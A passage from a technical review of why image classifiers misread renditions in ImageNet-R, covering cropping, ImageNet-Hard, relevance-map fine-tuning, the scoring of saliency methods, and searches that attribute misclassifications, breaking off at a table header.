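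Zooming also helps the newest general-purpose models, though for a different reason. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested seven vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on 601 questions about small objects in large photographs. Splitting each photograph into up to nine tiles raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points for Claude and Gemini models. A two-step method, in which the model first names the region it needs, did at least as well as tiling on Gemini and came within 2.5 points of it on Claude. The main problem was that online services shrink large pictures before the model receives them. A car 20 pixels wide in a drone photograph was only about 6 pixels wide when it reached Claude. GPT-6.1 Sol improved from 50.7% to 83.7%, but only because tiling stopped the service from rejecting the pictures. These results don't carry over easily to ImageNet-R,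 where the object usually takes up much of the picture.

### Pictures that no crop rescued

ResNet-50 misclassified 31% of ImageNet-R pictures in all 324 crops. These pictures account for 48% of its one-crop errors. A program that guessed at random 324 times, with repeats allowed, would fail on only about 20% of pictures, so the network must have been repeating the same few mistakes. These errors are the best candidates for recognition failures in the zoom study, but some may not be recognition failures, because a square crop around a long, thin object still contains background, and some labels may be wrong.

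ImageNet-Hard applies the same idea to a stronger network, CLIP-ViT-L/14, by collecting the pictures it misclassified in every crop. Taesiri and colleagues drew these pictures from seven sources: ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 (a newer test set of the same kind), ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet, and ImageNet photographs with added noise, fog and similar corruptions. ImageNet-R could have supplied at most about 240 pictures, the 0.8% of its images that CLIP never classified correctly, so the benchmark consists mostly of other kinds of images.

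Many of the original 13,925 pictures had debatable labels. The team removed 295 pictures that were obviously unusable, such as an all-black sketch labelled "great white shark". The first author then flagged 3,133 doubtful cases. Three students checked all of them, 38 others checked 50 each, and the team discarded 2,280. It also removed 370 pictures from classes that overlap, such as "tub" and "bathtub". That left 10,980 pictures. An estimated 14.7% of their labels are still wrong, so even a perfect classifier would score only about 85%.

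| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-Hard (2023) |
|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT-L/14 | 1.86% |
| AlexNet | 7.34% |
| ResNet-50 | 14.74% |
| Best of 68 OpenCLIP models | 15.93% |
| ViT-B/32 | 18.52% |
| EfficientNet-L2 (800-pixel input) | 39.00% |

CLIP's own score is low because of how the benchmark was built. ResNet-50 is far weaker than CLIP on most of the source datasets but scored much higher here, so the benchmark partly reflects weaknesses specific to CLIP. These scores date from 2023 and are not a reliable guide to what the best models of 2026 can do. More recent scores are hard to find.

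The team also used a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to sort EfficientNet-L2's mistakes by comparing the predicted and true labels. It classified 39.4% as confusions between related things, such as a bucket and a barrel, and 60.6% as confusions between unrelated things, such as a llama and a plectrum. The unrelated confusions often involved abstract pictures or objects in unusual forms. GPT-3.5 Turbo had only the two labels, so its sorting cannot show whether EfficientNet-L2 based its prediction on the llama or on something beside it.

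### Training the model to use the object

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, changed the network instead of the picture. They continued training already trained vision transformers until the models' explanation maps fell more on the object. The maps came from the team's earlier relevance method for transformers, in the version that multiplies attention weights by their gradients. Because the map is differentiable, backpropagation can find how to change the network's weights to alter it.

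Let $R$ be the map for a training picture, $S$ the object mask and $\bar{S}$ its inverse, which marks the background. A background loss pushes relevance outside the object towards 0, and a foreground loss pushes relevance on the object towards 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bg}} = \mathrm{MSE}(R \odot \bar{S},\, 0) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{fg}} = \mathrm{MSE}(R \odot S,\, 1)$$

MSE is the mean squared error. With these two losses alone, the maps come to resemble the masks but accuracy collapses. Chefer and colleagues therefore added a confidence loss, which rewards the network $f$ for becoming surer of whatever class it already predicts for the picture $x$. CE is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers:

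$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, \arg\max f(x)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,(2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bg}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fg}}) + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}}$$

The team gave the foreground loss a small weight partly to avoid forcing the network to treat every part of an object as equally important. The confidence loss uses the network's own prediction instead of the true label, so it does not directly teach the network which class is correct.

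The training set had only 1,500 ImageNet photographs, three from each of 500 classes, with masks drawn by people. The table gives averages over seven transformers that differ in size and training method. The share of errors removed is calculated from the other two columns.

| Test set | Average accuracy before | Change in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.1% | −0.8 | none |
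| ImageNet-A | 18.3% | +5.8 | 7% |
| ObjectNet | 36.3% | +5.0 | 8% |
| ImageNet-R | 35.8% | +2.7 | 4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 37.6% | +0.9 | 1% |

Masks from an automatic method worked equally well, with an average gain of 2.8 points on ImageNet-R. Classes outside the training set improved about as much as those in it, so the networks seem to have learned something general about where to look.

Chefer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on renditions to their backgrounds, since art and sketches often show an object against a uniform background or none at all. This explanation is plausible and fits the recognition view. The gain on ImageNet-R was also small compared with the ten points ResNet-50 gained from training on distorted photographs, although the networks differ.

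There is some evidence that the change in focus caused the improvement. The team measured how well the maps matched object masks on a separate set of photographs. The large AugReg transformer, whose overlap score rose the most (from 43.6 to 61.0), also gained the most on ImageNet-R (5.2 points). The small DeiT model, whose overlap score rose by 3.3, gained 1.1 points. Across all seven networks, the correlation between the two changes is about 0.8. Seven related networks are too few to rule out another cause, such as larger networks responding better to any further training.

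The team also removed one loss at a time, with mixed results on ImageNet-R. The standard base-size transformer, ViT-B, improved from 33.8% to 36.3% with all the losses, to 35.9% without the background loss, and to only 34.3% without the foreground loss. Its gain on renditions therefore came mostly from using more of the object, which is not quite what the attention view predicts. On ImageNet-A, the background loss mattered much more. For DeiT-B, the foreground loss made no useful difference on ImageNet-R, and removing the background loss left accuracy slightly below its starting point.

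*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) presents a later version of the method that replaces the object mask with masks of informative parts. A language model lists features for each class, such as "long beak" for a bird, and a segmentation model finds them in the training pictures. The experiments again used 1,500 photographs and covered ViT-B, DINOv2, DeiT-III and ConvNeXt-V2, all from 2023 or earlier.

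| Test set | Average gain, classes in training | Average gain, other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 7.3 points | 8.0 points |
| ObjectNet | 6.1 points | 6.5 points |
| ImageNet-R | 4.5 points | 2.5 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |

Results again improved less on renditions than on difficult photographs, and Elisha and colleagues again attribute this to plain backgrounds. On renditions, however, classes in the training set improved more than other classes, which did not happen on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet. If the method only reduced a general reliance on the background, both groups should have improved about equally. Part of the improvement on renditions may therefore come from learning which parts identify a particular class, which is closer to better recognition than to better focus.

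These results call for more caution than the original ones because the paper's tables are inconsistent. ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-R after training is 48.47% in one table and 36.69% in another. In a test that removes one loss at a time, the full method's accuracies for ViT-B are within 0.1 percentage points of those in the 2022 paper on six of nine test sets, which is surprising for a different method. The study therefore provides only weak independent confirmation.

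Another possible explanation for the small gains on renditions is that training hardly changed the networks' focus on them. Both teams trained on photographs and used photographs to measure how well the maps matched object masks. Training that shifts a network's focus to a photographed lighthouse may not do the same for a drawn one. If the focus on renditions hardly changed, many attention failures could remain uncorrected, and the 4% would be an underestimate. Checking this would require object masks for renditions and an explanation method that works on such images.

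## How explanation methods are scored, and what changes on renditions

Before using maps to diagnose errors on renditions, researchers have to decide which explanation method to trust. They usually choose by scoring the methods on photographs, but localisation scores and insertion and deletion tests both have problems on drawings and toys.

### Scores based on the object's position

The pointing game uses only the highest point of a map. For picture $n$, let $S_n(p)$ be the map's value at pixel $p$ and $B_n$ the region that contains the object, often a rectangle. The score is the share of $N$ pictures in which the highest point falls inside that region:

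$$\text{PG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_p S_n(p) \in B_n\right]$$

A stricter score uses the whole map. It adds up the map's values inside the object mask $M$ and divides by the total, which gives the share of the map's energy that lies on the object:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} |S(p)|}{\sum_{p} |S(p)|}$$

If a map's values add up to 200 and 120 lies on the lighthouse, $E$ is 0.6. Some versions count only positive values, which makes a difference when the classifier is wrong. Suppose the lighthouse's tower lowers the "candle" score and the night sky raises it. With absolute values, the tower's values still count as energy on the object, although all the evidence for "candle" came from the sky.

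Both scores are hard to interpret without a chance level. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, an extension of ImageNet with object masks. The average mask covered 18% of the picture, so a map that spreads its energy at random scores about 0.18. The rectangles around the objects covered 59%, and a randomly placed highest point counted as a hit in the pointing game 61% of the time.

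### Why localisation scores fail on errors

Suppose we knew that 70% of the evidence for "candle" came from the sky and 30% from the tower. A faithful map would have an energy share of 0.3 on the tower. A program that only traces edges might put 90% of its energy there and score 0.9. A researcher who chose the method with the higher localisation score would pick the edge-tracing program and miss the attention failure.

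Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, make this argument using the example of a baseball bat. People expect a network to recognise the bat by its own appearance, but it might use the hitter and the glove instead. A correct map would then highlight the hitter and glove and fail the pointing game. They conclude that the usual test does not separate whether the explanation is correct from whether the model is. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based maps, likewise notes that the model's errors are hard to separate from the map's.

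An energy share depends on both where the network's evidence was and how accurately the map shows it, so researchers must already know one to infer the other. On correctly classified photographs, they can at least assume that the network mostly used the object, though even that is often false. On an error, the same assumption would decide in advance whether the cause was an attention failure or a recognition failure.

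### Insertion and deletion

Insertion and deletion need no object mask. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both scores together with RISE. Deletion starts with the full picture and replaces its pixels in steps, beginning with those the map ranks highest. Insertion starts with a blank or heavily blurred copy and restores pixels in the same order. Let $x^{\text{del}}_k$ and $x^{\text{ins}}_k$ be the pictures after step $k$ of $K$, and $f_c$ the network's probability for the target class. The areas under the two curves are approximately

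$$\text{Del} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_c(x^{\text{del}}_k) \qquad \text{Ins} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_c(x^{\text{ins}}_k)$$

A good map should have a low deletion area, because removing the important pixels first makes the probability fall quickly, and a high insertion area, because adding them first makes it rise quickly. Suppose that over four deletion steps, one map makes the probability of "candle" fall to 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which gives an area of about 0.23. If another map gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, its area is about 0.48, so the first map ranks the pixels better.

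These scores suit errors better than localisation scores do, because a map that highlights the sky scores well if the sky produced the answer. But they can fail when evidence is redundant. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that needs only one of two features. Whichever feature the test removes first seems useless, because the other still produces the answer. If the lit lamp and the yellow glow were each enough for "candle", removing only the lamp would not change the answer.

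Converting scores to probabilities causes another problem. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues show in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that a feature can raise a class's score and still lower its probability, because it raises other classes' scores more. For example, in a network with only two classes and equal scores, if the tower adds 1 to "candle" and 3 to "lighthouse", the probability of "candle" falls from 50% to 12%. A map of the "candle" score marks the tower as positive evidence, but a deletion curve based on probability would rise when the tower is removed. This is quite likely when the classifier makes an error, because the object often provides some evidence for both the wrong class and the right one.

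### Does removing pixels make the picture unfamiliar?

The best-known objection to insertion and deletion is that they test networks on pictures with grey holes, which the networks never saw in training. The probability may fall because the network relied on the missing pixels, or because the altered picture is unlike its training data. Cai and colleagues cite work showing that one can search directly for the pixel order that changes the prediction most. Such an order gets an excellent score without describing how the network normally works.

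In 2019 Hooker and others proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). A researcher computes maps for the whole dataset, removes the highest-ranked pixels from every picture, retrains the network on the altered pictures and measures its accuracy. Because the network has now been trained on pictures with missing pixels, a large loss of accuracy should mean that the map found the important ones. By this test, many popular methods did no better than removing pixels at random.

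Cai and colleagues argue that the test is at fault here. ROAR is based on the assumption that a good map marks everything in a picture that could identify the class. But a map describes only what one trained network used, and the retrained network can learn from whatever the first network did not use. Zhou and colleagues similarly object that if two features work equally well, a retrained network can switch to the second and reach the same accuracy, which makes a map that marked the first look wrong.

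Cai and colleagues also identify a more specific fault in ROAR. It removes pixels from the highest value down, so strongly negative pixels remain. These often lie on the object, since parts of an object can count as evidence for another class. In their example, a kite was still visible after 90% of the picture's pixels were removed. Ranking pixels by absolute value fixed this. Accuracy after retraining fell to 6% below the result for random removal, so maps that had looked poor under ROAR now looked informative.

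The proposed alternative keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the rest, so a good map should preserve accuracy. To save time, it fine-tunes the existing network instead of training a new one, and the fastest version adjusts only the final layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, this takes about a hundredth of the computation.

I find the objections to ROAR convincing, and retraining has another drawback for diagnosing errors. It produces a different network, which may not repeat the original's error of labelling the lighthouse "candle". Retraining can therefore help to choose a method that works well on average, but it cannot verify the map of a single error. Adjusting only the final layer stays closer to the original network, but still changes how the network turns its features into an answer.

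Other researchers have tried to fill the holes more realistically, including by inpainting, which uses generative models to paint in plausible content. Cai and colleagues object that the researcher then loses precise control over what replaces the missing pixels. This could be a serious problem on a drawing, because a generator might continue the broken lines and restore part of the lighthouse that the test was supposed to remove.

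### Tests with a known answer

A better way to test faithfulness is to build a setup where the designer knows which regions the network could have used. The tests below do this by cutting connections inside the network, planting cues in photographs, or generating simple scenes.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, began with an existing grid test. The test joins four photographs from different classes into a 2-by-2 grid and measures the fraction of the positive map energy for one class that falls in that class's cell. A uniform map scores 0.25. The test uses only photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence, so each cell should contain strong evidence for its own class. But the network processes the whole grid, and a dog in one cell can raise the network's score for a similar breed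 in another, so a map that highlights both dogs might be correct.

Their stricter test, DiFull, removes this doubt. The network processes the four photographs separately and has a classification output for each. Each output depends only on its own photograph, so any energy on the other three is certainly wrong. Rao and colleagues also put the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class, even where the network could not have used it.

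Grad-CAM made this mistake, highlighting both pictures of the class although only one was connected to the output. This happened because Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions before weighting the feature maps, which discards the location of the useful evidence. RISE also did poorly, because a random mask that reveals the right cell usually reveals parts of other cells too. Gradient methods were nearly perfect, but this is weak evidence in their favor because the gradient for a disconnected picture is zero by construction. On the ordinary grid test, the same methods gave noisy maps when computed at the input.

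Rao and colleagues also found that comparisons between methods are often unfair. Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while gradient methods explain all of it. When the team applied Integrated Gradients and gradient × input at the last convolutional layer, both localised about as well as Grad-CAM on the grid test. Working at that layer also limits what a Grad-CAM map can show about an error. In a deep network, each cell of the layer can draw on a large part of the picture, so energy in a cell on the tower may partly reflect evidence from outside the tower.

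Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned photographs of birds to two classes, so that the bird no longer predicted the label. They then altered the photographs in one class by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. A network that ignored this cue could do no better than guess. Of 100 ResNet-34 networks, 70 scored above 95%, so they must have relied on the altered region, and a faithful map should have put nearly all its energy there.

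None of the five methods did so consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates each region's average contribution across many combinations of visible regions. It put 69% of its energy on altered regions that covered 40% of the picture, only 1.7 times the chance level. Maps also tended to highlight a watermark when it was present but not the place where it was missing, even though its absence identified the other class. Most methods put little or no additional energy on the cue as the networks' accuracy rose during training.

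Some tests with planted cues lack a reliable answer. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) released semi-natural pictures and networks intended to have known differences in how much each feature matters. Zhou and colleagues object that when both the object and the background predict the label, a network may use either, so the designer doesn't know which one the map should highlight. They retrained a network on a similar dataset of dogs and birds, and it reached high accuracy from the object alone, the background alone or both. Their own test avoids this problem by using random labels.

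Kim and colleagues generated small black pictures containing up to three white shapes: a letter, a large box and a small box. They set the labels so that a network had to follow a particular rule, and confirmed that it did by changing one shape at a time. When the rule depended on one shape, most methods put over half their energy on that shape, but input gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation did not. When the rule combined several shapes, every method scored lower, and maps from Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every shape, relevant or not.

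When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, scores fell again. The rules were the same, so a higher energy share on plain pictures doesn't necessarily mean that a network relies more on the object. Even under simple rules, every method's worst results were far below one half. White shapes on black are also closer to line drawings than anything else in these benchmarks, so maps of sketches may also highlight every shape, as some maps did here.

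### Do rankings hold across network types?

Most of these tests used convolutional networks. Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 explanation methods on eight networks, seven of them transformers or hybrids, using the same photographs and settings. The table shows the energy share inside the object masks for four of the six methods they scored this way, along with Grad-CAM's result in the pointing game. Grad-CAM++ weights each position separately, unlike Grad-CAM, and VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the picture.

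| Network | Grad-CAM, pointing game | Grad-CAM, energy | Grad-CAM++, energy | VarGrad, energy | Input gradients, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 (standard transformer) | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Swin-B (attention within windows) | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| PVT-v2 (attention on a reduced grid) | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
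| MaxViT-S (local and global attention) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| MobileViT (convolutional hybrid) | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| EfficientViT-B1 (linear attention) | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Random baseline | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Perfect scores in the pointing game fall to between 0.51 and 0.60 when scoring compares the whole map with the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM ties for first of the six methods on ResNet-50 but comes last on EfficientViT-B2. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which takes less computation than standard attention. Its final features varied much less across the image than Swin's, and Nishankar and colleagues suggest this is why Grad-CAM's highest point misses the object.

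Grad-CAM++ scores 0.97 in the pointing game on ResNet-50 but only 0.49, which is below chance, on ViT-B/16. Its weights involve a division, and when a network attends across the whole picture, the divisor can come close to zero, which makes the map unstable. Input gradients also drop, from 0.82 on ResNet-50 to between 0.58 and 0.65 on four of the transformers, close to the random baseline. A ranking of methods from ResNet-50 is a poor guide to other networks, since the average rank correlation between pointing-game rankings across all pairs of networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

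These results call for caution because the networks differ in size as well as design, and each result comes from one run. In one of the paper's plots, Grad-CAM ranks first on the hierarchical transformers, Swin-B and PVT-v2, but in its table SmoothGrad is clearly ahead on PVT-v2 (0.92 against 0.84). The localisation scores also measure how well each method marks objects in photographs, not how correctly it reports the network's evidence.

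The benchmark included a faithfulness measure, the correlation between the map's values on small random sets of pixels and the change in output when those pixels change. This measure could not distinguish the methods, because every average lay between −0.07 and 0.09, while scores for single pictures typically varied by more than 0.2. Each set contained only 224 values, less than half a percent of a picture, so the changes in output were probably too small to measure reliably. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to this configuration.

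For studies of ImageNet-R, the most useful number may be Grad-CAM's score of 0.58 on ResNet-50, which means that 42% of the map's energy lies outside the object even on ordinary photographs, most of which ResNet-50 classifies correctly. A "candle" map with 40% of its energy on the sky would therefore be normal, not a sign of an attention failure. Speed also matters when there are many errors to explain. At the benchmark's average speeds, maps for ResNet-50's roughly 19,000 errors on ImageNet-R would take about 8 minutes with Grad-CAM, 3.5 hours with RISE and 58 hours with a sliding grey square.

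### Stability when the prediction stays the same

If a slight change to a picture changes the map but not the prediction, it is hard to trust either map. Earlier stability tests often compared maps even when the prediction had changed, in which case the map should change too. To avoid this, *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) introduces a benchmark, FASS, that rotates, shifts, brightens or compresses a picture, or adds noise to it, and compares the maps only if the top class stays the same.

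The score is the average of three measures of agreement between the old map $A_1$ and the new map $A_2$:

$$\text{FASS} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\text{SSIM}(A_1, A_2) + \frac{\rho(A_1, A_2) + 1}{2} + \frac{|T_1 \cap T_2|}{|T_1 \cup T_2|}\right)$$

SSIM measures how similar the two maps look, $\rho$ is the rank correlation between their values, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the sets of positions of the 100 highest values in the first and second map. The table gives the results on ImageNet, averaged over four networks. GradientSHAP averages gradients at points between random baselines and the picture, and LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs when parts of the picture are hidden.

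| Method | SSIM | Rank agreement (0.5 = none) | Overlap of top 100 | FASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The paper labels the rank column as the correlation, but the overall scores can be reproduced only if those values are correlations rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On that reading, LIME's 0.582 corresponds to a correlation of 0.16, so the pixel order changed almost completely. Grad-CAM was the most stable method on all three datasets, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that its coarse grid smooths out small changes.

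They also report that rotation and shifting disturb maps more than changes in brightness and noise do. Part of this difference is an artefact of the formula, which compares the two maps pixel by pixel without rotating the first to match. A map that correctly follows the rotated object therefore loses points, though a coarse, blurry map loses fewer.

Other figures in the paper conflict. One table reports that predictions were unchanged for an average of 63.3% of ImageNet pairs, but given the highest values in another table, that average can be at most about 41%. Grad-CAM's scores for individual networks on ImageNet range from 0.790 to 0.829, but the paper reports their average as 0.722. The ranking of the methods is probably right because the gaps are large, but the exact values are doubtful.

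A stable map can be wrong, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar stress. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, attention rollout produced the most stable maps on ViT-B/16 because they were nearly flat and hardly depended on the picture. The FASS filter is still useful for studying errors. If the model still labels a compressed copy of the cartoon "candle" but the map has moved from the sky to the tower, neither map is a sound basis for diagnosing the error.

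### The same score on a photograph and a drawing

Renditions can change a localisation score even when the map is equally good. For example, a hypothetical map might place 60% of its energy on the object. That is 3.3 times the chance level in a photograph where the object fills 18% of the picture, but only 1.1 times in a drawing where it fills 55%. The score for the drawing gives almost no evidence about whether the network used the object.

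| | Photograph | Drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the picture the object fills | 18% | 55% |
| Energy on the object | 60% | 60% |
| Energy divided by chance level | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Highest possible value of that ratio | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Share of the possible improvement over chance | 51% | 11% |

The last row uses the formula $(E - a)/(1 - a)$, where $a$ is the object's share of the picture. This is fairer than the ratio when objects differ in size, because a perfect map always scores 1 and a random one scores 0 on average. But it becomes unreliable as the object comes close to filling the picture, because little background is left to distinguish a good map from a random one.

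For a line drawing, it is unclear what the mask should cover. The ink of a drawn lighthouse might cover 6% of the picture and the area inside its outline 55%. Suppose 30% of a map's energy lies on the ink and another 30% on the paper inside the outline. The map then scores five times the chance level against a mask of the ink, but only 1.1 times against a mask of the whole outlined area. The ink is arguably the better choice, because the paper inside the tower looks the same as the paper outside it. But Grad-CAM is too coarse to single out pen strokes, so it could never score well against an ink mask.

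A blank background also makes stray energy harder to interpret. If a map marks an empty corner, the method may be imprecise, or the network may have used the blankness, for instance because photographs of certain products often have a white background. The planted watermarks showed that the absence of something can be evidence and that maps represent such evidence badly.

### Grey and blurred pixels on a drawing

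Deletion often replaces pixels with grey, which hides the content of a photograph. But replacing the black lines of a drawing on white paper with grey only changes the drawing's colour. The network may still recognise it, in which case the class probability stays high and a correct map gets a bad deletion score. In a drawing of a lighthouse, a coarse map that removes the whole tower at once leaves a grey silhouette of it on white paper. Rao and colleagues note that a blanked patch can still influence a network through its shape and position, and in a drawing that shape may be the main thing that identifies the object.

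White fill erases the lines, but it makes the score depend heavily on how fine the map is. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and falls in proportion to the ink removed. A map that ranks the ink first, 6% of the pixels, has a deletion area of about 0.03. If a coarse map ranks the whole outlined region first, 55% of the pixels, most of them blank paper, must be filled to remove all the ink, and the deletion area is about 0.25. That is about nine times the first score, although both maps identify the same object as the evidence.

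Insertion has a similar problem at the start of the curve. A heavily blurred photograph keeps its main colours and layout, such as a dark sky with a yellow glow. A blurred line drawing is almost blank paper, so the network starts with less evidence and the area under the curve tends to be smaller. A cartoon with large flat areas of colour loses much less to blurring. Insertion areas therefore can't be compared across styles, even for the same network and method.

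These difficulties are less severe for toys, sculptures and detailed paintings, which have texture and usually fill their outlines. A sensible evaluation across ImageNet-R would repeat each test with several fills, compare each map with a random pixel order on the same picture, and report results for each style separately. A ranking of methods that held for grey, white and blurred fills would be much more credible than one that held for grey alone.

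### Benchmarks and masks for ImageNet-R

No published benchmark appears to have scored explanation methods on ImageNet-R. Even broad comparisons use other images. For example, *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) tests eight methods on six networks, using satellite images, ordinary ImageNet pictures, and pictures of food and places.

Localisation scores would need object masks, but ImageNet-R has class labels and no object outlines. The masks in ImageNet-S are for ImageNet's photographs, so they can't be used for ImageNet-R. *Saliency-Bench* (2023), a collection of annotated datasets for scoring maps, describes the human effort of annotation as a main obstacle. Automatic segmentation would take less human effort, but a program trained mostly on photographs may fail on the same abstract drawings that classifiers get wrong. The masks would then be least accurate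 on the misclassified images, which matter most here, so people would have to check at least a sample from each style.

Some tests can avoid hand-drawn masks. On a clean line drawing, the dark pixels already form an ink mask. A researcher could also cut out renditions once and paste them onto chosen backgrounds, so the object's position would be known in every new picture. The grid tests need no masks and would work with four renditions in place of four photographs. However, they require pictures that the network classifies correctly with high confidence, so they could show whether a method works on drawings in general but not whether it works on those the network gets wrong.

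## What the maps show on misclassified images

Most tests of explanation methods use pictures that the network classifies correctly, but diagnosing an error requires a map of that error. Researchers have built search methods for failure attribution, which means finding the regions responsible for a wrong prediction. These searches can often find a small part of a misclassified photograph that the network labels correctly when the rest is hidden. This suggests that the network could recognise the object, but the evidence is weakened by the fact that the search tries many combinations of regions and is given the correct label as its target.

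### How LiMA searches for the right label

*Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a search method called LiMA. It divides the picture into regions, which are either 49 superpixels (patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours) or the segments outlined by Segment Anything, a program that separates objects and their parts. The researcher supplies the true class. LiMA starts with every pixel set to 0 and reveals one region at a time, each time choosing the region that gives the highest value of an objective.

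Let $S$ be the set of visible regions and $I \setminus S$ the rest of the picture. Let $\phi$ be the network's feature vector for a picture, scaled to length 1, and $t$ the vector that represents the true class. For CLIP, $t$ comes from the text for the class, and for an ordinary classifier it comes from the final layer's weights. The objective is

$$\mathcal{F}(S) = 20\,\phi(S)\cdot t + 5\,\big(1 - \phi(I \setminus S)\cdot t\big) + 0.05\left(1 + \frac{\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i}{\log C}\right) + 0.01 \sum_{s \in S} \min_{s' \neq s} d(s, s')$$

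The part with weight 20 rewards regions that resemble the true class when shown alone, and the part with weight 5 rewards regions whose removal makes the image resemble that class less. The other two parts matter little. The first favours confident predictions, using the probability $p_i$ of each class $i$ and the number of classes $C$. The second favours variety, using the distance $d$ between each region's features and those of the most similar region in the set.

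For the cartoon lighthouse that a network labels "candle", LiMA would first test each of the 49 regions individually. If the middle of the tower gave the highest value, LiMA would keep it and test adding each of the other 48. Ranking every region this way would take 1,225 trials, but LiMA reduces this to 805 by also moving one of the eight least useful candidates to the bottom of the ranking at each step. The explanation is the set of regions visible when the score for "lighthouse" rises above the score for "candle".

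### Results on misclassified photographs

Chen and colleagues collected 2,000 misclassified ImageNet photographs, two per class, for each of three models that connect pictures with text: CLIP, ImageBind and LanguageBind. They recorded the highest probability the true class reached as regions of each photograph appeared, and the table gives the averages. HSIC-Attribution measures how strongly the output depends on each region across random masks, Grad-ECLIP is a gradient method for CLIP, and EAC estimates the average contribution of each Segment Anything region.

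| Method | CLIP, up to 25% visible | CLIP, any amount visible | ImageBind, up to 25% | LanguageBind, up to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.271 | 0.488 | 0.243 | 0.097 |
| HSIC-Attribution | 0.215 | 0.346 | 0.171 | 0.079 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.220 | 0.412 | not tested | not tested |
| EAC | 0.100 | 0.340 | 0.106 | 0.140 |
| LiMA, superpixels | 0.568 | 0.758 | 0.535 | 0.384 |
| LiMA, Segment Anything | 0.644 | 0.788 | 0.664 | 0.540 |

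These figures are average probabilities, but they imply a minimum share of errors corrected. For the average to reach 0.788, at least 58% of the photographs must have had a set of regions that gave the true class a probability above one half, which makes it the top class. With no more than a quarter of the picture visible, the minimum is 29%. CLIP could therefore name the object in many of these photographs once enough of the picture was hidden.

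LiMA's lead over the other methods is less informative, because LiMA searches for sets of regions that bring out the true class, and such sets score higher. RISE builds its map from random masks and does not search for the best combination. When Chen and colleagues used only the part of LiMA's objective that makes the visible regions resemble the true class, ImageBind's average with up to a quarter of the picture visible was 0.503. It was 0.082 with only the part about removal and 0.535 with both.

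The misclassified images also contained more regions that worked against the true class. The team compared 1,000 of ImageBind's errors with 1,000 of its correct predictions, and the errors had more steps at which revealing a region lowered the model's response to the true class by more than 0.5. We would expect this if part of the image were pulling the model away from the right answer, but it doesn't show whether that part was the background or the object.

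### Explaining the wrong label as well

*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs the search twice on each misclassified image, once for the true class and once for the class the network chose. If the two classes were "candle" and "lighthouse", the searches would show which regions best support each label.

PhaseWin also reduces the number of trials. It tests all the remaining regions once, rather than at every step, and accepts the best. It then compares the other regions' gains with the best region's. It shortlists promising regions for closer testing, drops very weak ones, and leaves the rest for the next full round.

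The table gives insertion scores (the average probability of the target class as regions appear) for 2,000 misclassified ImageNet photographs per network, each divided into 50 regions. "Full greedy search" tests every remaining region at each step, as LiMA's basic version does. CLIP RN101 is a CLIP model with a convolutional network, and ResNet-101 is a deeper version of ResNet-50.

| Method | CLIP RN101, wrong class | CLIP RN101, true class | ResNet-101, wrong class | ResNet-101, true class |
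|---|---|---|---|---|
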